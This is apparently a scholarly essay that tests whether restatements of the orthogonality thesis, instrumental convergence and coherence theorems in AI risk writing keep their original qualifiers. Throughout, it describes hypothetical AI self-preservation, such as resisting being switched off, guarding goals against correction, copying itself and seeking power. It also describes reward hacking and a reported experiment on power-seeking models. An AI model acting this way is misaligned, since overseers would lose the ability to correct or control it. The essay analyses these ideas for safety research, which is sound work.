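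Other summaries use some form of "independent". In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, Betz (2017) describes cognitive abilities as "largely independent from" final goals and adds that they "do not determine" those goals. The second phrase is close to Bostrom, but the first could be a claim about correlation. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) turns the thesis into a claim about how AI differs from people. It uses "orthogonality" to mean that AI's problem-solving methods are separate from the human way of forming goals.

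Critics also state the thesis more strongly than Bostrom did. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his 2012 wording in full and explain its qualifier "more or less" sensibly. But they then criticise the premise "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals", which omits the qualifier. They also say that on this view any goal is "as good as any other", although Bostrom had explained that the thesis is compatible with objective moral facts. Cannon restored "more or less" when presenting the paper to LessWrong readers in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*.

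Elsewhere in the paper, Müller and Cannon treat the thesis as a claim about probabilities. They say it is "incompatible with the orthogonality thesis" for a superintelligence to be more likely than other minds to reach a particular moral insight. Bostrom's wording instead supports Dung's view, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, that the thesis could be true even if a superintelligence were very likely to be moral.

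Heylighen's 2026 paper contains both a strong version of the orthogonality thesis and an accurate one. Heylighen calls the paperclip scenario unrealistic because it assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, but then defines the thesis as the claim that "in theory" an intelligent agent could pursue any goal. Heylighen argues against the thesis partly on the grounds that intelligence shaped by evolution always comes with values. Bostrom also thought that evolved creatures, even aliens, would probably have familiar motives, but he contrasted them with artificial minds.

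The table compares short versions with Bostrom's 2012 thesis. "None" means that the change in wording makes no important difference to its strength.

| Year | Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Armstrong, abstract | "independent of each other" | Modal strength, quantity |
| 2013 | Armstrong, narrower thesis | "can exist having more or less any final goals" | Conditions (two added) |
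| 2014 | Bostrom's book | "could in principle" | None |
| 2014 | *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* | "pretty much any level of intelligence" | None |
| 2017 | Betz | "largely independent from" | Modal strength unclear |
| 2021 | Müller and Cannon | "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals" | Quantity |
| 2022 | Denkenberger and colleagues | "essentially arbitrary" | Modal strength, subject |
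| 2025 | *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* | "independence" of "problem-solving" | Subject |
| 2025 | *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* | "doesn't guarantee" | None |
| 2026 | *Architectural Wisdom* | "logically independent" | Quantity, in the next sentence |
| 2026 | *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* | "largely independent" | Modal strength unclear |
| 2026 | Heylighen | "an absolute separation" | Modal strength, quantity |

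These versions are not a representative sample, but they don't fit the idea that the thesis grew stronger with each retelling. The word "independent" was used almost from the start, and one of the most cautious versions is from 2025.

### From "possible" to "likely"

Suppose that engineers could give a machine any one of a million goals, ten of which would be safe for humanity. If they chose at random, the chance of a safe goal would be one in 100,000. If they aimed for a safe goal, the chance could be 90%. The orthogonality thesis is true in both cases.

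Statistical independence wouldn't show that AI will probably be dangerous either. If the second team succeeded equally often with clever machines and stupid ones, intelligence and goals would be independent, but most of its machines would be safe. The case for probable danger also depends on a premise about how machines get their goals.

One candidate is that the process resembles a random draw. In a review essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) recalls that people at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, liked to say that a "random mind" almost surely wouldn't care about humans. Goertzel thinks this may well be true but points out that an AI designed and taught by humans isn't a random mind. Goertzel adds that the laws of physics would in principle let your head turn itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody spends much time worrying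 about that.

Another difficulty with the random-draw premise is that the share of goals that are safe depends on how you count goals, and there is no obvious right way to count them. "Maximise paperclips" could be one goal or a billion, depending on whether each size and colour of paperclip counts separately.

In one sentence of his 2012 paper, Bostrom adds a premise that is not part of the thesis. He says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. If so, careless or hurried engineers might well produce an AI with a strange goal. The claim is plausible for a machine whose programmers write its goal by hand, because "count the grains of sand" is much shorter than a full description of what people care about. It is less obvious for systems that learn from human writing, since these, according to Heylighen, pick up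 human values as they learn.

Petersen (2016), summarizing Bostrom's scenario in *Superintelligence as superethical*, similarly writes that there is "no special reason" to think a superintelligence will share our values, because its intelligence will have a different history from ours. This mainly removes a reason for optimism. A forecast of danger would also require showing that, without such a reason, a superintelligence's goals will probably be bad.

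Dung gives the most specific premise about training. In standard reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward function that its designers specify. Dung observes that designers can train a system to do well on more or less any reward function, even a trivial one like the score in a video game. When the function is badly designed, capable systems often exploit it, for example by moving in circles forever to collect points. If reward functions determine a system's goals, current methods can produce capable machines with goals that nobody wanted.

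Dung concludes only that this gives "some reason" to think the thesis holds for superintelligences trained in this way. Nobody knows whether designers could teach a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks using any reward function they liked, and Dung says the argument doesn't show how hard it would be to give an advanced AI good goals. To conclude that the risk of catastrophe is significant, Dung also assumes that superintelligence is likely to exist and that giving it harmless goals is very difficult, and calls both assumptions "strong".

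Bostrom's thesis by itself supports a weaker conclusion. If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, we shouldn't be certain that a machine is safe just because it is intelligent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* draws roughly this conclusion from the thesis, arguing that if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek something, we shouldn't be "*extremely* confident" before deployment that our own agent won't seek it. Goertzel could accept this without changing any of his forecasts.

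### What the weak thesis is for

Defenders can reply that Bostrom and Armstrong meant the thesis to answer people who think a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be good, and never meant it to establish that AI is likely to be dangerous. Armstrong calls the view they were answering "surprisingly common" and cites published examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, summarized the lesson of orthogonality partly as "AIs are not automatically nice".

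A commenter on the 2022 forum post quoted Yudkowsky's summary and objected that it doesn't show that AI is likely to be misaligned. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had said immediately afterwards that there were "further reasons" why the problem might be hard, a passage the first commenter hadn't seen.

The view that intelligence brings goodness also has serious philosophical support. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then be motivated to act morally. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that sincere moral judgements motivate.

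Dung replies that the third assumption is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A machine might write excellent ethics papers and then turn everyone into paperclips. Philosophers who accept the assumption would say that the machine had never made genuine moral judgements, but it would be just as dangerous.

The weak thesis is therefore useful against a view that some people hold. But that doesn't justify citing Bostrom for the claim that a machine's goals will be arbitrary, or treating the thesis as most of the case for expecting disaster.

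### Does "intelligence" keep one meaning?

Müller and Cannon's main objection would remain even if they restored "more or less". They examine an argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which in this debate mainly means a risk of human extinction. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

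Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing, while in the second it means skill at reaching a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning.

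Müller and Cannon argue that if we use the general's kind of intelligence throughout, the second premise needs much more support, because people do reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. If we use the soldier's kind, it is unclear how the machine would get out of control. A chess program knows nothing about the world beyond the board. If it learned enough to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, they ask, why wouldn't it also realise that some things matter more than chess?

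Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill at reaching goals is enough for both premises. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to protecting ecosystems needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal, even if it can reflect as well as any general intelligence.

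There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and its paperclips unless it changes its goal, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal will lead to more paperclips.

This answers the objection that the line between what the machine would and wouldn't realise is arbitrary, provided that the machine has one fixed final goal and judges everything by it. Häggström doubts that humans' final goals, if they have any, are this clear, and thinks this may be why we change our minds about what to live for. Whether an AI would be more like the paperclip maximiser or us depends on how people build it.

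## Does instrumental convergence say that every advanced AI will seek power?

Neither of the two papers usually cited for the claim that every advanced AI will seek power makes that claim. Omohundro wrote in 2008 about "drives" such as self-protection, and Bostrom wrote in 2012 about instrumental goals such as acquiring resources. Both allowed for exceptions. Power has little explicit role in either paper, as Christian Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Later writers used "power" as a general name for such goals, since survival, money and knowledge all help an agent get what it wants.

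### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), a web page for the 2008 paper, Omohundro wrote that the drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" "unless explicitly counteracted". An engineer who designed an advanced AI to accept being switched off would not have refuted this, because the claim is about what happens if nobody takes care to prevent the drives.

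The condition is easy to lose even in Omohundro's own words. In a ten-minute talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the example was a chess robot that would cause trouble "unless" its designers were very careful. Over the next few sentences, Omohundro said, without repeating the condition, that the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. A listener would understand that the "unless" still applied, but any of those later sentences quoted alone would read as an unconditional prediction.

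The word "counteracted" doesn't imply that this is easy to do. Omohundro considered locking a system out of its own code, or making it feel a kind of revulsion at changing itself, but expected an intelligent system to find a way around either. In the talk, Omohundro recommended building human values into the system's goals. Omohundro later wrote that there was "no evidence that it's extremely hard" to create goals aligned with human values, although simple proposals tended to go wrong.

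Omohundro also gave three exceptions to a system's drive to preserve its goals. A system whose goal refers to the contents of its own memory might best achieve that goal by overwriting it. A system might also delete parts of a goal that take up a lot of storage and seem unlikely to matter. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and tell its rivals, to deter them.

A short restatement of a claim can keep the claim's conditions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, then you should try to stay on. Omohundro says this applies to "almost any simple goal", except "perverse" ones such as turning yourself off. The sentence is about what such a system *should* do to reach its goal. Claiming that the system will do it is a further step.

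A 2014 press release about a later paper by Omohundro had the headline *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, but its text kept the caveat, describing autonomous systems as a threat "unless they are designed very carefully".

### Bostrom's three versions and their exceptions

Bostrom's abstract, as mentioned earlier, is bolder than his formal statement. His three wordings also differ in which agents and goals they cover.

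| Place in the 2012 paper | Which agents | Which final goals | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Those with enough intelligence | Any of "a wide range" | "will pursue" |
| Sentence introducing the thesis | "almost any intelligent agent" | "almost any" | "likely" |
| Formal statement | "many intelligent agents" | "a wide range", in "a wide range of situations" | "likely" |

Only the formal statement mentions situations, and most of Bostrom's exceptions depend on the agent's situation. He discusses five instrumental goals: survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. For each, he describes cases in which an agent would have little reason to pursue it.

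Survival is useful to an agent whose goal extends into the future, but software that can copy itself doesn't have to care about any particular copy. An agent might also change its own final goals to win others' trust. For example, it might come to value keeping promises for their own sake and let potential partners verify this. It might also change its goals because it wants to be more compassionate or to save storage space.

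An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own, and knowledge takes time and effort to acquire. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. New technology can also require more resources than it is worth.

Bostrom's argument about resources is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has the technology to colonise space with little effort. Such an agent might want unlimited resources even if its only goal were to make 32 paperclips, because it could keep using more resources to check that there really were 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. An agent that lacks this technology or has equally powerful competitors may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the investment. Bostrom writes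 that competition creates strategic complications that "we do not currently fully comprehend" and that may be important qualifications to his argument.

That exception could matter a great deal in practice, because a new AI system would start out among people, governments, companies and other AI systems. The thesis doesn't cover whether it could ever escape competition with them.

Bostrom's conclusion is also more modest than the abstract. He says we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence with a goal like calculating the digits of pi would leave humans alone, because "in many situations" it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats.

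### A quotation with the wrong date

Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), the paper behind the 2021 theorem on optimal behaviour, quotes Bostrom's formal statement and cites his 2012 paper. The quotation describes the agents likely to pursue these goals as "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", but the wording in the 2012 paper is "many intelligent agents".

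The longer phrase comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. John Danaher quoted the same wording that July in a post about the book for IEET, a technology think tank. Turner and colleagues therefore seem to have copied the thesis accurately but cited the wrong work.

The two versions differ slightly in meaning. A million copies of one chess program would be many agents but not a broad spectrum of agents, so the book claims more variety. "Situated" is a reminder that agents act in particular circumstances. Both versions keep "likely" and both wide ranges, so the only harm from the mistake is some confusion for readers who look up the 2012 paper.

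### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

The formal statement contains two claims joined by the word "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them and adds a third, which arguments about catastrophe need:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
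- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses bank robbery to explain the difference between the first two claims. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. The third claim is stronger still. Most people want to earn money, far fewer would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

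The example works because Thorstad cares about several things. A paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips, and would hold back only if robbing the bank were likely to lead to fewer of them. So whether Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization depends partly on what else an agent wants. Bostrom's thesis doesn't specify this, and its "likely" and "many" allow for agents like Thorstad.

Some recent restatements of instrumental convergence are weaker than Bostrom's version. Thorstad quotes three papers, including one by Dung, that define it as Goal Realization alone. This is harmless as a definition, but a writer who uses it still needs an argument that an AI will do what would be useful for its goals.

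Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence relies on the idea that something can "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that it therefore needs an account of what promoting a goal means. One candidate is raising the probability that the goal is achieved.

### When nobody knows what the agent wants

Instrumental convergence is appealing partly because it seems to allow predictions about an agent whose final goals are unknown. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested how much it can predict by imagining agents with randomly selected desires. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to an agent and what a superintelligent agent will pursue.

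Gallow found that random desires make an agent more likely to make some choices, but don't guarantee any of them. According to Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, if we assume little about how an agent is designed, only three tendencies remain: preserving its options, preserving its current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

The list doesn't include seizing power, and Gallow argues that seizing power doesn't simply follow from keeping options open. Disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. But the list still gives some reason for concern, because an AI that tries to preserve its current goals may resist when people try to correct those goals.

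Tarsney partly defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, after defining both terms precisely. An agent has more power, on this account, if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. Tarsney then imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals come from a random process that favours no outcome over another. Suppose it must choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. There are three strengths of convergence:

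- *Weak*: the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position.
- *Strict*: it is more likely to choose that position.
- *Absolute*: it chooses that position with probability 1.

Tarsney proves that convergence is strict if one position offers everything another does and something extra. Convergence is absolute if the first position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction. Survival usually fits one of these descriptions, because an agent that stays alive can normally still choose to do nothing.

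But most real choices involve trade-offs. A career in politics opens some possibilities and closes others, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will tend to choose. An agent that is happy with almost any outcome mainly wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few outcomes it likes. We can't say which position is better for an agent without knowing something about its goals.

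Near-absolute power is different, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents of this kind, unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to try. If no agent can hope for that much power, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI systems will do. For different reasons, Tarsney and Bostrom both make the prediction depend heavily on whether the agent has strong rivals.

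### Coffee, cancer and Carlsmith's six premises

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated instrumental convergence with the line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes. Even without a fear of death, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off if it understands that it couldn't fetch coffee afterward. This is a good answer to people who think that only evolved creatures could care about survival.

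It is also a claim about usefulness, and it doesn't establish how far the robot would go. Another of Russell's examples addresses that question. A superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. If a system really had that single goal and could carry out the plan, it would be hard to fault its reasoning.

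Thorstad objects that we can't assume a superintelligence would understand its instructions so crudely. This is plausible, but a system could understand what people want without being motivated to do it, as Dung's example of an imaginary author of ethics papers showed. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the cancer example without ruling it out.

Joe Carlsmith avoids making instrumental convergence carry the whole argument. Carlsmith's case for existential risk, as Thorstad presents it, has six premises about what will be true by 2070:

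1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

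Instrumental convergence mainly supports the third and fourth claims. The fourth covers only "some" misaligned systems. Carlsmith also qualifies the point about incentives, writing that an agent pursuing problematic objectives will "generally" have reason to gain power, "other things equal".

Carlsmith also states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Thorstad removes this condition and says so in a footnote. The condition matters for estimating the probability that all six premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, that probability would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Multiplying six unconditional probabilities would generally give the wrong answer, because the premises aren't independent.

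Defenders can also say that their worry doesn't depend on every advanced AI seeking power. Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about". That is a fair point about policy, but it needs evidence that the chance is anywhere near 50%. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals.

### Restatements from 2014 to 2026

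The undated entry *Basic AI drives* on the old LessWrong wiki makes the inference that Thorstad warns about. It starts with goals that "most intelligences" will have. It then says that some goals are instrumental to "almost all possible final goals", and concludes, "Therefore, all advanced AIs will pursue these instrumental goals." The conclusion changes "almost all" to "all" and assumes that AIs will pursue a goal because it would be useful to them.

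Danaher's 2014 post also has a rule about "all agents", but with a stricter condition, since it covers only things that would help an agent "no matter what" its final goals are. Hardly anything would meet that condition, and Danaher notes that even survival wouldn't help an agent that wanted to destroy itself immediately.

People who restate Omohundro's claim have often kept its condition. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarize him as claiming that sufficiently advanced systems "would, by default, have incentives" to pursue certain subgoals. The EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* entry keeps "unless explicitly counteracted", but extends the claim from sufficiently advanced systems to "virtually any AI system", which would seem to include simple systems such as spam filters.

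*Institutional AI* (2026) states that convergent goals appear "regardless of final objectives". The surrounding sentences qualify this, with a "might" beforehand and Bostrom's restriction to a wide range of final goals afterwards. The paper also states that the instrumental convergence thesis "establishes" that some instrumental values are convergent, although this is the thesis's own claim and still needs to be established.

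The table compares these versions with Bostrom's formal statement, except for the two that restate Omohundro.

| Year | Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Danaher, for IEET | "all agents" | Quantity, but with a stricter condition |
| 2016 | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | "would, by default, have incentives" | Modal strength (weaker) |
| 2022 | EA Forum | "virtually any AI system" | Subject |
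| 2022 | *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | "almost any final goal" | Quantity; conditions (no mention of situations) |
| 2026 | *Institutional AI* | "regardless of final objectives" | Quantity, evidential status |
| 2026 | Clark | "whatever their terminal goal" | Quantity, evidential status |

Bostrom worded the claim in several ways, and the second 2022 version shows why that is a problem. It goes beyond his formal statement, but he wrote "almost any final goal" himself in the sentence before that statement. His wording does not similarly support "regardless" and "whatever" in the 2026 versions. Clark concedes in reply to Gallow that a reason to seek something, with no indication of its strength, gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

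The people most worried about AI sometimes state the thesis cautiously. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims only that an AI's instrumental goals are "a bit more predictable" than its final ones. It compares them to refuelling, which almost every driver has to do sometimes, wherever they are going. But drivers stop refuelling when the tank is full, so the comparison supports Goal Pursuit better than its catastrophic version.

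Tests of trained models could justify dropping some of the conditions, and they have made one less important, because power-seeking is no longer only a claim about imaginary ideal agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 experiment in which language models trained to maximise their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions. The more recent evidence that Thorstad discusses in 2026 does not justify saying that "every" advanced AI will seek power. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. That is weak evidence about how an AI agent would act, and Thorstad describes GPT-4o as far from the best model. Thorstad also argues that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the catastrophic version, but the cases in the paper mostly involve simple systems,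 such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. A writer can now say that some trained models seek power in some settings, but saying that "many" will, or that it is "likely", still requires evidence about the goals and circumstances of the systems in question.

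## What follows from the fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function?

Almost nothing follows about how an AI system will behave, unless we also know what its utility function can depend on. If the function can depend on everything the system has ever done, even a robot that only twitches maximises one. Some writers have left out this condition when citing theorems about utility as evidence that advanced AI will pursue goals, and others have left it out when dismissing utility theory as irrelevant to AI.

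### The theorem and its conditions

The best-known theorem about utility dates from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single set of numbers can describe an agent's choices under uncertainty. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it in terms of lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's preferences between lotteries must meet four conditions:

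- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity*: a tiny change in the probabilities never abruptly reverses a preference.
- *Independence*: mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers.

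If an agent meets all four, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. A lottery with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3, so the agent would prefer it to a guaranteed outcome worth 2.

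The agent only has to choose as if it knew these numbers and calculated with them. The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. Levine's example is a trajectory, the whole sequence of events from start to finish.

### From money pumps to advanced AI

Anyone who uses the theorem to predict what an AI will do has to explain why the AI would meet the four conditions. The usual explanation is that an agent that breaks them will waste money.

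Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose this person has a slice of mushroom and will pay a cent for any slice they like better. They pay a cent to swap it for pineapple, another to swap the pineapple for onion, and a third to swap the onion for mushroom. They end up with mushroom again, three cents poorer. (In the essay, only the first swap costs a cent, so the loss is one cent.) Philosophers call this a money pump. The buyer has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, here keeping the original slice, would have been better in one respect and worse in none.

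Yudkowsky describes a similar way to take money from people who break the independence condition. In a slightly adapted version of a well-known experiment, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is a 50% chance of facing the first one, so no set of utilities fits both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires $1 million to have more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, and the second requires it to have less. Before a coin toss decides whether they get to play, someone with both preferences would pay a cent to switch from the certain $1 million to the $5 million gamble. If they then got to play, they would pay another cent to switch back.

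The coherence argument applies this reasoning to advanced AI. The page *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* on Arbital, an explanatory website Yudkowsky wrote for, starts from the idea that incoherent preferences lead to harmful behaviour, such as paying to go round in circles. Strong and general enough optimisation should remove such behaviour wherever a better alternative takes little computation to find. For example, the agent may notice that it is wasting money and modify itself, or its programmers may object to paying for circular taxi rides. So, other things being equal, we shouldn't expect to be able to predict any incoherence in a very advanced agent. This conclusion is about what we can predict, and the agent may still have flaws too subtle for us to spot.

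The 2017 essay has caveats too. Yudkowsky notes that perfect coherence is usually too expensive to compute, and ends by offering expected utility as an "interim answer" about how an advanced AI might look to us "by default and barring special cases". He concedes in a footnote that nothing in the essay is "really a coherence theorem per se". But in the main text he calls one of his results "one coherence theorem", and someone who remembers only the title will remember a stronger claim. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* is more open about its simplifications. It describes what the theorems say only "broadly speaking" and warns that "nailing down caveats" makes the real proofs more complicated.

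### A utility function for any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) accepted that a superintelligent agent would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, but argued that this rules out no behaviour. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of everything that happens and everything the agent does, and 0 to every other possible history. Whatever the agent did, its behaviour maximises this function. This works for a robot that twitches constantly and for an agent that always picks the option labelled "A".

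Shah's version of this construction gave the agent a point for every step at which it did what it was going to do anyway. A commenter pointed out that this can fail if the history can end early. A robot that walks off a cliff on its third step scores three points, but by stepping aside it would give up one point and might then collect hundreds more. The all-or-nothing version avoids this problem. Shah replied that the post had assumed a history without an end, in which case both versions work.

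### What can count as an outcome

The pizza buyer passes Shah's test. If the history in which they pay three cents to go from mushroom to mushroom has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, they have maximised utility perfectly. They fail if utility can depend only on what they have at the end. No utility function can rank onion above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom and mushroom above onion, and they have finished with the same kind of slice and less money. Calling this a failure still assumes that they would rather have more money, as Yudkowsky says in a footnote. Someone who wanted to finish the day with mushroom pizza and exactly three cents less would have made no mistake.

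Any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, but circular preferences don't fit any utility function over final holdings. Both statements become misleading when the qualifiers "over whole histories" and "over final holdings" are dropped. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2024) includes its qualifier from the start, by defining an agent's values over the state of the world at a chosen final time.

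Utility can be defined over final states or over whole histories, and neither choice is obviously right for AI. Final states leave out things that people reasonably care about. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the time in Paris. Defining utility over whole histories accounts for such preferences, but then the theory no longer excludes any behaviour. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by proving that, in environments with certain symmetries, seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, not for all of them.

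Shah later gave another reason to doubt that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem could show that AI is dangerous. If a powerful AI would be dangerous in our world, it would presumably also be dangerous in a world where it could predict everything with certainty. But in that world there would be no real lotteries, and the theorem would imply little more than that the AI ranks outcomes consistently. It would be very surprising if we could deduce a catastrophe from that.

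### When reward depends only on the present

Reinforcement learning usually allows a narrower class of functions. The reward at each step can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Researchers call this a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of histories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

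For example, a designer might want a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, but not mind which. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable behaviours better than all the others.

To see why in a smaller example, suppose a designer wants an agent to act differently in each of two states, and the same two actions are available in both. The agent can take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the other way round. For both of these behaviours to be optimal, the two actions must be equally good in each state. But then taking action 1 in both states is also optimal, which the designer wanted to rule out.

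Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable behaviours for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation. Nearly every variation had at least one set that no Markov reward could express.

Restating this as "some behaviour doesn't maximise any reward" goes too far, because a reward of 0 everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. The interesting question is whether a reward can single out a particular behaviour. If an agent's action depends only on its current state, a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in that state and 0 for anything else singles out its behaviour, at least in the states it actually reaches. This works even for the pizza buyer, with a reward for each paid swap. Markov rewards can't single out some behaviours that depend on the past, such as choosing a direction at random and then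 sticking to it.

The theorem therefore shows that, in finite environments, Markov rewards cannot express everything a designer might want. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues gave only a counterexample for each kind of task, and that three later papers found exactly when a reward can express particular kinds. Abel and colleagues did provide an efficient algorithm for checking any one case.

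### How both sides lost the condition

Shah wrote the post to correct the impression, left by Yudkowsky's talks and essays, that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had claimed this. One reviewer thought the claim was only that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximiser. The popular version swaps the condition and the conclusion. Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives can be misread in a similar way. It defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish, so anyone who skips the definition could think the paper had shown that AI systems will have goals.

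*What do coherence arguments actually prove* (2024) attributes to Yudkowsky the view that "any (or virtually any)" sufficiently advanced AI must be an agent that maximises expected utility. This may be a fair account of what he believes, but that claim is much stronger than the Arbital argument, which was about what we could predict, other things being equal.

Some of Shah's readers dropped the condition and made the opposite mistake. One section of the post is headed "All behavior can be rationalized as EU maximization" (EU is expected utility). A reviewer complained that many people had come away thinking that coherence arguments are much harder to apply to real systems than they are. The reviewer's example was a bacterium swimming in search of food. Its resources are limited, and once we specify them, utility theory makes predictions about the bacterium that could turn out to be wrong.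 Shah agreed, and accepted that the phrase was misleading in isolation, but saw no way to make the point without something like it.

The title of Shah's post has changed too, from "imply" to "entail", though the old wording survives in the title of a reply. "Entail" is more precise, because in everyday English evidence can imply something without proving it. The new title denies only that goal-directed behaviour follows logically, which is all the construction can show. One commenter calls the title false and says it has led many people astray, while another calls it "good as written".

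A year after the post, Shah explained that it was meant only to point out that the case for worrying about AI rests on intuition and has not been proved mathematically, not to refute that case. Shah thought people probably would build goal-directed agents, but for other reasons.

### Does coherence make goals more likely?

Ronny Fernandez's reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), preserves the old title of Shah's post. Fernandez called Shah's argument "technically sound" but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah answered that the reply relied on an interpretation of "goal-directed" that had already been considered and rejected in an earlier post.

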